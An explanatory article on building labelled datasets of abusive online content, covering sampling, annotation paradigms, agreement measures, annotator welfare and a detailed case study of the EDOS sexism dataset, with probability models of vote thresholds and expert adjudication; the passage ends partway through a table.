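# Annotator welfare and expert adjudication in labelling abusive online content

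## How abusive posts become labelled training data

Software that detects sexism, hate speech or harassment online learns from examples. Its developers collect posts, and people called annotators read each one and give it a label such as "sexist" or "not sexist". A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then learns the wording that goes with each label. Platforms use classifiers to hide posts or pass them to a human reviewer, and social scientists use them to measure how much abuse circulates. The annotators' labels determine what the software treats as abuse, and annotators have to read a lot of abuse to produce them.

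Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, counted 135 datasets of labelled abusive content in 36 languages. The steps for building them are broadly similar, and one comment can illustrate them: "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished." Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, use it as an example of a backhanded compliment, one of the milder kinds of sexism in a scheme that runs up to threats of violence. The comment contains no slur or threat, and some readers will find it sweet while others will find it patronising.

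### Finding the posts

Researchers begin by downloading posts in bulk, most often from Twitter (now X), which supplied 70 of the 135 datasets. Many replace usernames and links with placeholders. A project may collect a million posts but can afford to label only a few thousand.

Choosing posts to label at random works badly because abuse is rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers read 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. At that rate, a project that wants 1,000 hateful posts has to go through about 345,000, which means over a million readings if three people read each post. Narrower categories are even rarer. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) searched existing datasets for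 online gender-based violence, which includes threats, harassment and the publishing of private details, and found 17 cases in one sample of 45,000 Kenyan posts.

So projects use boosted sampling, which means picking posts that are more likely than average to be abusive. The usual method is to search for keywords (73 of the 135 datasets). Other projects collect whatever is posted on particular pages or by particular users. All of these methods skew the result. A search for hateful words would miss the flowers comment and pull in plenty of posts that use the same words innocently. A few authors can also dominate a dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, note that two accounts wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in one of the field's most cited datasets, so a classifier trained on it may partly be learning how two people write.

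Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to avoid word lists. They trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, scored a large random collection of tweets, kept every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold, and sampled from those. Annotators labelled 14.1% of the sample hateful. The method still misses some of what the older datasets missed. Active learning, in which a model retrains after each round of labels and selects the next posts for people to read, depends less on those datasets. In a retrospective test on the same data, it found about 80% of the hateful posts at half the cost.

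Boosting increases annotators' exposure, meaning the amount of abusive material each person reads, when a project labels a fixed number of posts. A project with money for, say, 20,000 labelled posts will show its annotators far more abuse if it boosts, with fewer harmless posts to break it up. Across the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 36.7% of the content was abusive on average. Someone reading 1,000 posts from an average dataset in that review would see 367 abusive ones, compared with about three hateful ones in 1,000 random tweets. The comparison is rough because "abusive" is a wider category than "hateful". Boosting doesn't change how many abusive posts people must read to produce 1,000 abusive examples, because it only removes harmless posts.

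### Deciding what to ask

Before anyone labels the flowers comment, the project team has to decide what to ask annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches that were often blurred in earlier datasets. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the team keeps their differences as data. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written definition and set their own views aside.

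Suppose three annotators read the comment, and one labels it "sexist" while two label it "not sexist". Under the descriptive approach, nobody has made a mistake, and the result is that one reader in three finds the remark sexist. If the project is prescriptive and its guidelines count any compliment that implies women are innately frail as sexism, either the two who answered "not sexist" misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. The labels or the guidelines then need fixing, which is why Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under this approach "a call to action".

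The right approach depends on how the labels will be used. A company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy, while a researcher studying how opinion divides needs annotators' own opinions. To collect opinions, Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, suggests a prompt that opens with "In your opinion".

Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly split 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The first group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and average agreement between annotators was 74%. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and agreement was 94%. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreement was 73%. Telling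 people to be objective therefore didn't measurably raise agreement without detailed guidelines. The researchers had picked tweets that earlier annotators disagreed on and balanced men and women in each group to encourage disagreement, so the two low figures probably exaggerate how much people differ over ordinary posts. The 94% figure shows that annotators applied the same rule, but doesn't show whether the rule was a good one.

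Guidelines usually have to change once annotators apply them to real posts. Zhang and colleagues met their annotators after each of the first two batches (sets of posts released together, with a pause or review before the next) and found that their definition of gendered content didn't work for posts that insulted a man with a slur for women. They decided to treat such posts as "gendered, but in most cases not gender-based violence", and annotators relabelled the earlier posts under the new rule. Outsiders often can't check such decisions, because only 16 of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review came with detailed guidelines.

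### Labelling, settling and releasing

Annotator training ranges from a full course to none. Wang and colleagues found onboarding training in 13 of their 135 datasets, and about half of the datasets came with no clear account of quality checks. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples in every chunk of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed them had to redo the whole chunk. Redoing a chunk is good for the labels, but it also means the annotator has to go through the same material twice.

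Annotators then label independently, without seeing one another's answers. Two or three people per post is common. If they all agree, the post is finished. If they don't, it is a contested post, and the project needs a rule. Take the flowers comment with its one "sexist" and two "not sexist":

- By majority vote, the label that more than half chose wins, and the comment enters the dataset as not sexist.
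- If the agreement threshold is 3 of 3, the vote falls short and the comment goes to expert adjudication: a more experienced person reads it and sets the label, possibly against the majority.
- With a soft label, the dataset records that one annotator in three said "sexist". Bhandari describes a commercial example, Google's Perspective API, which trains on a score of 0.3 when 3 of 10 annotators find a text toxic.

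Majority vote and adjudication both produce a gold label, the single answer treated as correct in training and testing. In Wang and colleagues' survey, disagreements were settled by simple majority in 48 datasets, by additional annotators in 27 and by meetings in 8. Contested posts were discarded from 9 datasets, which therefore lack the hard cases.

The last step is to release the dataset. Some projects publish the text with names removed. Others, including Tonneau and colleagues, publish only tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text must fetch it from the platform. This respects users who delete their posts, but the dataset shrinks as posts disappear. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one such dataset lost over 60% of its content within 12 months, and warn that abusive posts disappear faster than others. Projects can also choose whether to release each annotator's answer or only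 the gold label. If they release only the gold label, nobody can later tell that annotators disagreed about the flowers comment.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different people give the same labels. The raw percentage flatters, because two people who label at random will still coincide quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of such measures, gives the formula as κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀), where pₒ is the share of posts on which two annotators agree and p꜀ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here is an invented case with 100 posts:

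| | B says sexist | B says not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says sexist** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A says not sexist** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 20 + 60 posts, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says "sexist" 30% of the time. If their answers were independent, they would both say "sexist" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of posts and both say "not sexist" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so p꜀ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

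If sexism is rare, the two annotators might both say "sexist" on 2 posts and both say "not sexist" on 78, with the same 20 disagreements. Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement rises to 79% and kappa falls to about 0.05. The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes an eye study in which examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the answers were "yes", and 0.77 after the answers were rebalanced with agreement kept at 53. Boosted sampling can therefore raise a dataset's kappa without anyone labelling more carefully, and comparing kappas between datasets means little unless the share of abusive posts is similar.

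For more than two annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Middling values are normal in this field, even with trained native speakers and written rules. Tonneau and colleagues got 0.50 overall, with 0.36 for Spanish and 0.65 for Turkish. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, kappa was 0.78 when annotators followed full guidelines and 0.20 when they used their personal judgement. In a descriptive project, that 0.20 mostly reflects how divisive the posts are rather than bad work.

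### Who does the reading

Of the datasets Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, experts or trained workers labelled 44%, crowdworkers labelled 33%, and a mix of the two labelled 11%. "Expert" here can mean a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice or an undergraduate with modest training.

Terms of work differ just as much. Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 annotators at $5 to $24 an hour, depending on country, education and experience. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes four temporary workers from a staffing agency, paid $15 an hour for roughly 20 hours a week over eight weeks. For *Activating the Annotator* (2026), workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific read plausibly hateful posts for 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Zhang and colleagues worked with women who were members of, or consultants to, civil-society groups in the regions concerned. A project can hold regular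 meetings with four temps or a handful of activists, but it is much harder to notice when an anonymous crowdworker is struggling.

Annotation is a different job from content moderation. A content moderator decides whether a post stays on a platform. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) describes moderators often making these decisions in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift, on video and images as well as text. An annotator usually works with text, and the label doesn't immediately remove the post but helps train a model that may later classify millions of others. Workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) gave the example of annotators who don't know queer culture and label drag performances as harmful, after which moderation systems take such posts down.

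Annotators and moderators are still exposed to some of the same material, and *Locating Risk* (2025) treats them as one group of "content workers" with shared risks. Evidence from moderators is therefore relevant to annotators, but evidence about a full-time moderator who watches violent video does not transfer well to a student who reads sexist comments for two months.

### Kinds of psychological harm

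Studies of these workers measure different things under similar names. Short-term distress is the mildest. *Secondary distress in violence researchers* lists worry, tension, headaches and tiredness among the signs of distress, and says it may be an early form of poor mental health. Fatigue is the loss of concentration after hours of repetitive judgement. Harmless posts cause it too, and it usually passes with rest. Burnout concerns the job as a whole. *Prospective Study of Police Officer Spouse/Partners* defines it as exhaustion, cynicism or detachment, and a sense of being ineffective. Impossible quotas could cause burnout even without abusive content.

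Desensitisation is a weakening of an annotator's reaction to abusive content. It is hard to study because an annotator who has stopped reacting may report less distress and seem to be coping well. It might also change the labels, if remarks that once seemed sexist start to seem ordinary.

Vicarious trauma is lasting psychological harm from repeated contact with accounts or depictions of harm to others. *Psychological risks experienced by interpreters in the domestic violence cases* describes it as a negative change in a person's inner experience caused by engaging empathetically with such material. *"Preventing the Pain" When Working with Family and Sexual Violence* adds that it is cumulative, though a single bad exposure can trigger it, and reports a standing criticism that the concept doesn't explain why the same material harms one person and not another. A related term, secondary traumatic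 stress, refers to a specific set of symptoms, but many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a clinical diagnosis, with symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) reports one case linked to moderation work, which shows that this can happen, but not how often. Surveys generally measure something less definite than a diagnosis. Spence and DeMarco gave moderators separate questionnaires for distress over the past week, for secondary and vicarious trauma, and for wellbeing over the past two weeks. A high score on any of these is a reason to see a clinician, but it does not establish that a moderator has PTSD.

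## How one sexism dataset was labelled

The comment about delicate flowers is an example of one type of sexism in the labelling scheme for EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a dataset of 20,000 English-language posts. Kirk and colleagues built it at the company Rewire, with funding from Meta AI. They made it for SemEval, a competition in which research teams train classifiers on the same data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) introduces an Arabic sexism dataset and uses a definition of sexism that builds on the one in EDOS.

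Kirk and colleagues released their guidelines, every annotator's answers and an ID for each annotator. Other researchers have since used those answers to work out how often annotators disagreed and how often an expert overruled them.

### The posts and the questions

Half of the posts come from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. People wrote them between August 2016 and October 2018, and annotators labelled them in spring 2022. On Reddit, the team drew comments from 24 forums connected with four communities, including "incels" and men's rights activists. The team then chose posts for labelling in six ways, such as selecting those that contained sexist keywords or those that had received very different scores from a general toxicity classifier and a classifier trained on sexism. In the final dataset, 4,854 posts (24%) have the label "sexist".

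Annotators first decided whether a post was sexist, which the guidelines define as abuse directed at women because of their gender, or because of gender combined with another identity such as race or religion. The abuse can be implicit. Sexist posts also received one of four categories and one of 11 finer types:

| Category | Posts | Finer types, with number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 443 | Threats of harm (80); incitement and encouragement of harm (363) |
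| Derogation | 2,271 | Descriptive attacks (1,024); aggressive and emotive attacks (961); dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification (286) |
| Animosity | 1,665 | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults (910); claims of fixed gender differences, and stereotypes (596); backhanded compliments (91); condescending explanations or unwelcome advice (68) |
| Prejudiced discussion | 475 | Supporting mistreatment of individual women (107); supporting systemic discrimination against women (368) |

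The team wanted 11 types that didn't overlap, but posts often fit more than one. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) point out in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* that a post can dehumanise a woman and contain a gendered slur, yet an annotator has to pick one label. They reviewed 100 contested EDOS posts and judged 76 of the disagreements reasonable, mostly because annotators had chosen different labels that each fitted.

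Annotators could also flag abuse aimed at other groups, such as racism or antisemitism. By majority vote, they flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 posts labelled "not sexist". Counting only the posts labelled sexist would therefore underestimate how much abuse people read.

### Choosing the annotators

Kirk and colleagues recruited 19 annotators from their network of freelancers. All identified as women and had worked on hate speech before. The team chose women to reduce implicit bias in the labels and to involve the people whom sexism harms most. Annotators earned £16 an hour, and those doing expert work earned £20.

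Twelve of the 19 annotators answered an optional survey about themselves. Eleven of the 12 were 30 or younger, 11 had a degree, and seven were British. All 12 had seen other people targeted by online sexism, and seven had been targets themselves. Having been a target may help an annotator notice a subtle insult, but may also make the reading more personal. Kirk and colleagues don't report whether the annotators who had been targets found the work harder.

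Every annotator had to pass a screening test of 200 posts covering all 11 types. The team had already settled the correct answers, and 57 of the posts were sexist. It also gave the same posts to 176 crowdworkers, with seven answers per post, to see whether cheaper labour would do. Here is how often each group's majority vote was right:

| | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not, on sexist posts | 96% | not given separately |
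| Sexist or not, on non-sexist posts | 4% | not given separately |
| Sexist or not, on all 200 posts | about 30% | 96% |
| Category, on the 57 sexist posts | 28% | 84% |
| Finer type, on the 57 sexist posts | 14% | 72% |

The crowdworkers' 30% is calculated from the two figures above it. By majority vote, they labelled about 192 of the 200 posts sexist, and they were less accurate than random guessing would have been. Accuracy that low suggests that many of them misunderstood the task, or that something was wrong with how it was set up. The trained annotators' score is also somewhat inflated, because the team used the same 200 posts to choose whom to hire. The test was still a sound reason not to use that crowdsourcing set-up for 20,000 posts, but it's weak evidence about crowdworkers in general.

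A later study got a less extreme result. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had UK crowdworkers relabel 1,200 EDOS posts using the relevant parts of the original guidelines, and collected up to 23 answers per post. The majority called 406 of the posts sexist, compared with 299 under the original labels. Across these posts and 400 from another dataset, the crowdworkers' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, which means their agreement was barely above chance. Even with the guidelines, they weren't applying the shared rule that EDOS needed because Kirk and colleagues had chosen prescriptive annotation.

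The team says it used trained annotators partly because it could monitor their welfare and update the guidelines in response to their feedback.

### When an expert decided

Three annotators labelled each post. They saw it on its own, without the surrounding thread or any information about the author. EDOS then used two agreement thresholds:

- For the yes/no label, the threshold was 3 of 3. If even one annotator disagreed, an expert decided.
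- For the category and the finer type, the threshold was 2 of 3. An expert decided only if no two annotators gave the same answer.

Suppose the flowers comment was one of the 20,000 posts. These invented votes show what the rules would do with it:

| Question | The three answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not? | Not sexist, not sexist, sexist | An expert decides |
| Which category? | Animosity, animosity, derogation | Animosity |
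| Which category? | Animosity, derogation, prejudiced discussion | An expert decides |
| Which type? | Backhanded compliment, stereotype, condescending explanation | An expert decides |

In the last row, all three types belong to animosity, so the annotators agree on the category, but an expert still has to decide the type.

Kirk and colleagues don't say how a post got its type when an expert overruled two "not sexist" answers. Only one annotator would have given the post a type, so two of the three couldn't have agreed on one, and the expert presumably chose it as well.

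They don't explain why they set different thresholds either, but cost is a likely reason. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (*Explaining Matters*, 2025) calculated agreement on the finer types for all 4,854 sexist posts. By their figures, all three annotators agreed on only about 17% of posts, averaged across the types. A 3-of-3 rule would have sent around 4,000 sexist posts to an expert just to settle the type. The 2-of-3 rule sent about 1,860 (38%), where no two annotators agreed. Some of these three-way splits probably include a "not sexist" answer, since annotators who gave that answer didn't choose a type.

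The four experts were two women among the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators. *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth, 2023), a report from one of the competing teams, describes the same thresholds but mentions only two experts. The count of four comes first-hand from Kirk and colleagues.

None of the four experts was independent of the project. The two authors had helped design the scheme, so they could say what a rule was meant to cover but would have found it harder to notice that the rule was odd. The other two came from the team whose disagreements they were settling. Kirk and colleagues don't mention any arrangement to stop these two from ruling on posts they had already labelled, so this may sometimes have happened. They also don't say whether experts could see the three votes before deciding, which might have swayed them towards the majority.

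This is a reasonable way for a prescriptive project to get consistent labels, but it doesn't provide outside confirmation that the labels are right. An outsider might have read the flowers comment differently from all four experts, and the process would not have revealed it.

### What the experts changed

Leonardelli and Casula (2023), in *DH-FBK at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, used the released answers to count disagreements on the yes/no question. Annotators had disagreed on 885 (22%) of the 4,000 posts set aside for testing classifiers.

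Pandya and colleagues' figures for the whole dataset imply a slightly lower rate. The final yes/no label matched the majority's answer for 96.64% of posts and the minority's answer for 85.09%. Where all three annotators agreed, Pandya and colleagues counted the shared answer as both, so a unanimous post matches twice and a contested post matches once. The two percentages therefore add up to 100% plus the unanimous share, which makes that share 96.64 + 85.09 − 100, or about 82%, and leaves about 18% contested. It isn't clear why this estimate differs from the other one.

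Depending on which is right, experts decided the yes/no label for between 3,700 and 4,400 posts. They overruled the majority on about 670 posts (3.4% of the dataset) and upheld it on more than four out of five contested posts. The project therefore paid for five to seven expert readings for each label that changed.

The changes also went in both directions, so the share of posts labelled sexist was almost the same after adjudication (24.3%) as it would have been under majority vote (24.4%). Majority vote would therefore have been enough to estimate how common sexism was in the dataset. The individual labels matter more for training a classifier, and about 670 of them would have been different without the experts.

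Experts had much more influence over the finer types. Khan and colleagues list 476 sexist posts whose final type differs from the annotators' labels, which seems to mean that an expert chose a type none of the three had picked. The extreme case is backhanded compliments, of which the dataset has 91. The three annotators never all chose that type for the same post. They gave three different labels to 79% of the 91, and 34 are among the 476 posts. A classifier trained on EDOS therefore learns mostly what four people considered a backhanded compliment.

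### Batches and wellbeing

The team gave annotators a new batch of posts every two weeks for two months, about four in all. Between batches, the team could answer questions and revise the guidelines. The schedule also limited how much anyone could read at once, although Kirk and colleagues don't mention a daily limit or compulsory breaks. They also don't say whether annotators went back to earlier posts when the guidelines changed, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did.

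The paper describes three wellbeing measures. Annotators could contact the researchers at any time through a group messaging forum, they received a wellbeing survey when the labelling ended, and the team promised them a debrief. Kirk and colleagues say they also followed protocols for supporting annotators and monitored their welfare throughout, but they don't explain how they monitored it.

The paper reports that, overall, the annotators surveyed felt that the team had adequately supported their mental health and made the process as safe as possible. It does not report how many people answered, what the questions were or whether anyone disagreed, although it gives the number of replies and a breakdown of the answers for the survey about demographics.

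Even with figures, a survey at the end can't show whether anyone's wellbeing got worse during the two months without an earlier measurement for comparison. It also comes too late to help someone who struggled in the first batch. The respondents were freelancers reporting on a client who might hire them again, so they had a reason to answer favourably. The conclusion is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the work did no harm or that any particular measure helped.

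A few annotators suggested a debrief workshop on the project's findings, and the team committed to holding one "in the coming months" so that annotators could see what their work had contributed. The paper came out before the workshop was due, so it doesn't cover the workshop itself.

### How much abuse each annotator read

Kirk and colleagues don't report exposure, but their numbers allow an estimate. Three readings of each of 20,000 posts makes 60,000 readings. If the 19 annotators shared them equally, each person read about 3,160 posts:

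| Final label | Readings per annotator |
|---|---|
| Sexist | about 770 |
| Not sexist, but flagged as abuse of another group | about 330 |
| Not sexist and not flagged | about 2,060 |

Roughly 1,100 of the posts each annotator read, a little over a third, were abusive in some way. Counting only the sexist posts would miss 30% of the abuse. Each fortnight, an annotator would have read about 790 posts, 190 of them sexist.

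Of the 770 sexist posts each annotator read, about 70 threatened or encouraged harm to women, including about 13 direct threats. Around 140 used slurs casually, with no intent to attack women. The 70 posts about violence might be harder to read than the 140 with casual slurs, so the severity of the posts matters as well as their number.

Time is harder to estimate because the paper doesn't give the hours worked. Labelling 3,160 posts would take about 18 hours at 20 seconds a post, or about 53 hours at a minute a post. Even the slower pace comes to only six to seven hours a week, which is part-time work.

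These averages understate some people's exposure because they leave out the screening test, the pilot tasks used for training and all of the expert work. If the four experts divided the contested yes/no labels equally, each read another 900 to 1,100 posts, plus any that annotators had agreed were sexist but disagreed about the type. Two of the experts did this in addition to their ordinary annotation, so the most experienced annotators probably had the highest exposure. Some annotators may also have done more first-round work than others. The released data include annotator IDs, so anyone could replace the equal split with an actual count for each person.

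The team released another two million posts without labels, which competitors could use to adapt their models to the language of Gab and Reddit. Kirk and colleagues note that this is cheap and spares annotators the harm of labelling more posts.

### Checking the labels for errors

After the competition, Kirk and colleagues looked at the ten best classifiers for the yes/no question. On 162 of the 4,000 test posts, all ten gave an answer that didn't match the gold label. Two women among the authors reread 100 of these posts to see whether the classifiers or the labels were wrong.

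They attributed 76 errors to the classifiers and 24 to the labels. Of the 24 labelling errors, 17 were sexist posts labelled "not sexist" and seven were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 29% for the missed posts and 71% for the false alarms. The missed posts were typically stereotypes phrased as speculation, such as a comment wondering why birth control might lead women to have more sex with "the top guys". A typical false alarm was "This woman is just stupid", which insults a woman without saying anything about her gender.

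The paper classes nine of the 24 as grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could have changed the answer. Many of these involved criticism of an individual woman. Without the rest of the conversation, annotators often can't tell whether the writer is annoyed with her or is using her to make a point about women, and they may fill the gap from their own experience. The other 15 were clearer mistakes.

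The 24% error rate applies only to posts on which ten good classifiers all disagreed with the label, so it cannot be taken as the rate for EDOS as a whole. A wrong label is one of the main causes of such disagreement. If a plainly sexist post is labelled as not sexist, good classifiers will call it sexist and all be marked wrong. The sample also contains unusually difficult posts, which both classifiers and people are more likely to misjudge. Leonardelli and Casula's classifier, for instance, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 on test posts whose annotators all agreed and 0.68 on those whose annotators disagreed.

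If 24% of all 162 posts had the wrong label, that would be about 39 errors, or only about 1% of the test set. The true rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked the other 3,838 posts, and a classifier trained on EDOS may have learned to repeat some of its mistakes. To estimate the rate properly, someone would need to reread a random sample, ideally someone from outside the project, since the two authors who did this check were almost certainly the two who had served as experts.

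Some disputes can't be resolved from the released data. During the competition, a participant challenged one of the labels in a forum thread, *Incorrect Labels* (thalari, 2022). The comment expressed surprise that some people hadn't stopped to rape women, and it was labelled "not sexist", but the participant thought it should be labelled incitement. Replying for the organisers, Hannah Rose Kirk said they couldn't comment on why the annotators had chosen the label, but suggested the comment might be sarcastic, or might express prejudice against another group by implying that its members were prone to threatening women. The individual votes can show whether the annotators were unanimous about such a post, but not what they thought it meant.

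## What vote thresholds and expert review do to labels

In EDOS, experts reread every post on which annotators had split over the yes/no question, and they changed fewer than one label in five. Basic probability can show when so much rereading is worthwhile. The calculation uses simplifying assumptions that are partly wrong, and some of its conclusions depend on them more than others do.

Suppose three annotators label each post "sexist" or "not sexist", each is right 80% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. The 80% is invented but plausible, since two such annotators would agree on 68% of posts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), close to the 72% agreement that Rahman and colleagues report on whether tweets were hateful.

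### The basic calculation

| Annotators who are right | Calculation | Share of posts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8³ | 51.2% | Right |
| 2 | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 38.4% | Right |
| 1 | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² | 9.6% | Wrong |
| 0 | 0.2³ | 0.8% | Wrong |

All three annotators are right on 51.2% of posts and two of the three are right on another 38.4%, so majority vote is right on 89.6%. The annotators are unanimous on 52% of posts and split on the other 48%. If an expert who is right 90% of the time reviews every split post, the expert correctly labels 0.9 × 48 = 43.2% of all posts. Adding the 51.2% on which all three annotators were right gives 94.4%. A perfect expert would raise the total only to 99.2%, because nobody reviews the 0.8% of posts on which all three annotators were wrong.

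On contested posts, the majority is right 38.4 / 48 = 80% of the time, which is exactly as often as one annotator working alone. This holds for any level of accuracy. If each annotator is right with probability p, the majority's accuracy on contested posts is

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p.

Two opposing votes cancel out, which leaves one annotator's opinion, so an expert improves the labels only if the expert is more accurate than a single annotator. Otherwise, expert review adds readings without making the labels more accurate. If the expert is right with probability e, the gain is 3p(1 − p)(e − p), or 0.48 × 0.10 = 4.8 percentage points here.

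A project can check this by having two experts independently review some of the same posts. Few do, although two adjudicators saw a subset of the data in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which is about errors in medical text. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of posts. If they agree on only 68%, they are probably no better than the annotators in this example. High agreement is less informative, because both experts might misread a post in the same way.

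Expert review also compares well with other ways of using people's time:

| Rule | Labels right | Readings per post |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80% | 1 |
| Two annotators, with an expert if they disagree | 92.8% | 2.32 |
| Three annotators, majority vote | 89.6% | 3 |
| Three annotators, with an expert if they aren't unanimous | 94.4% | 3.48 |
| Five annotators, majority vote | 94.2% | 5 |
| Up to five annotators, stopping when three agree | 94.2% | 3.63 |

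A five-person majority is about as accurate as three annotators and an expert, but it takes two extra readings per post instead of 0.48. The expert's advantage is smaller if the project stops asking once three annotators agree, which gives exactly the same labels as a full five-person vote and cuts the extra readings to 0.63. Two annotators and an expert do better than a three-person majority with 23% fewer readings, but the expert's readings, 6,400 for 20,000 posts, would all fall on one person or a few people.

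The project could also use its readings to label new posts. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, trained classifiers on 12 datasets after flipping some of the labels at random. Relabelling old examples sometimes produced a better classifier than labelling new ones. Relabelling helps most when annotators are moderately accurate. At 90% accuracy, a three-person majority is already right 97% of the time, so more votes add little.

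### When most posts are not sexist

How far a project can trust a vote depends on the share of posts that are sexist. Suppose the share is 24%, as in EDOS, and annotators correctly label 80% of sexist posts and 80% of the others. Before anyone votes, the odds that a post is sexist are 24 to 76. Each "sexist" vote multiplies those odds by four (0.8 / 0.2), and each "not sexist" vote divides them by four.

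| "Sexist" votes | Share of all posts | Chance the post is sexist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 12.9% | 95% |
| 2 of 3 | 16.5% | 56% |
| 1 of 3 | 31.5% | 7% |
| 0 of 3 | 39.1% | 0.5% |

A 2-of-3 vote for "sexist" is right only slightly more than half the time, and it would be wrong more often than right if fewer than 20% of posts were sexist. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of random tweets were hateful. At that rate, a post with three "hateful" votes would have only a 16% chance of being hateful if annotators misjudged a fifth of posts. The actual chance would be higher, because most random tweets are plainly harmless and annotators would misjudge fewer of them. Still, boosted sampling makes positive labels more reliable as well as cheaper to find.

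Judging by the table, it seems best to send an expert only the 2-of-3 posts. That takes 0.165 extra readings per post, about a third as many as reviewing every contested post, and overall accuracy rises from 94.4% to 95.2%. Less review gives better labels here because "not sexist" is already right for 93% of the 1-of-3 posts, while the expert is right only 90% of the time. Even if the expert called one of those posts sexist, the chance that it was would be only 42%.

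However, the project would find fewer of the sexist posts. For 20,000 posts, 4,800 of them sexist, the results are:

| | Majority vote | Expert reviews 2-of-3 posts | Expert reviews all contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right | 89.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Sexist posts found | 89.6% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| Sexist posts missed | 499 | 684 | 269 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 268 | 851 |
| Posts the expert reads | 0 | 3,302 | 9,600 |
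| Sexist posts the expert reads | 0 | 1,843 | 2,304 |

An expert who sees only the 2-of-3 posts can remove "sexist" labels but never add any, so this rule misses more sexist posts than majority vote. Reviewing the 1-of-3 posts as well finds 415 more sexist posts but creates 584 more false alarms. Leaving aside the expert's time, that is worth doing if missing a sexist post is at least 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The expert reads almost three times as many posts but only 25% more sexist ones, so exposure to sexist content increases much less than the amount of reading.

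Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested setting the vote threshold by how serious each of the two kinds of error is. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as judging whether a program was correct. Compared with majority vote, this method reduced the average loss by 13%, and allowing for mistakes the models shared raised the reduction to 16%. None of the tasks involved abuse, so the gain may be a different size when people label abusive content, but the same logic applies to their votes.

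### When annotators make the same mistakes

The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is the least realistic one, and the EDOS figures don't fit it. Annotators disagreed on 18% to 22% of the posts. If their mistakes were independent and every post were equally hard, that rate would mean each annotator was right about 92% to 94% of the time. On contested posts, the majority would then have been right as often as a single annotator, and perfect experts would have overruled the majority on 6% to 8% of those posts. The experts actually overruled it on 15% to 18%. Either the experts were less accurate than the annotators or, as seems more likely, the contested posts were harder than the rest.

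To see how hard posts affect the calculation, suppose that 80% of the posts in the dataset are easy and 20% are hard, and that annotators label 90% of the easy posts and 40% of the hard ones correctly. Their average accuracy is still 80%. Suppose the expert labels 95% of the easy posts and 70% of the hard ones correctly, which averages 90% as before.

| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes concentrated on hard posts |
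|---|---|---|
| Three-person majority | 89.6% right | 84.8% right |
| Five-person majority | 94.2% right | 85.7% right |
| Three annotators, with an expert on contested posts | 94.4% right | 90.2% right |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 6.9% |

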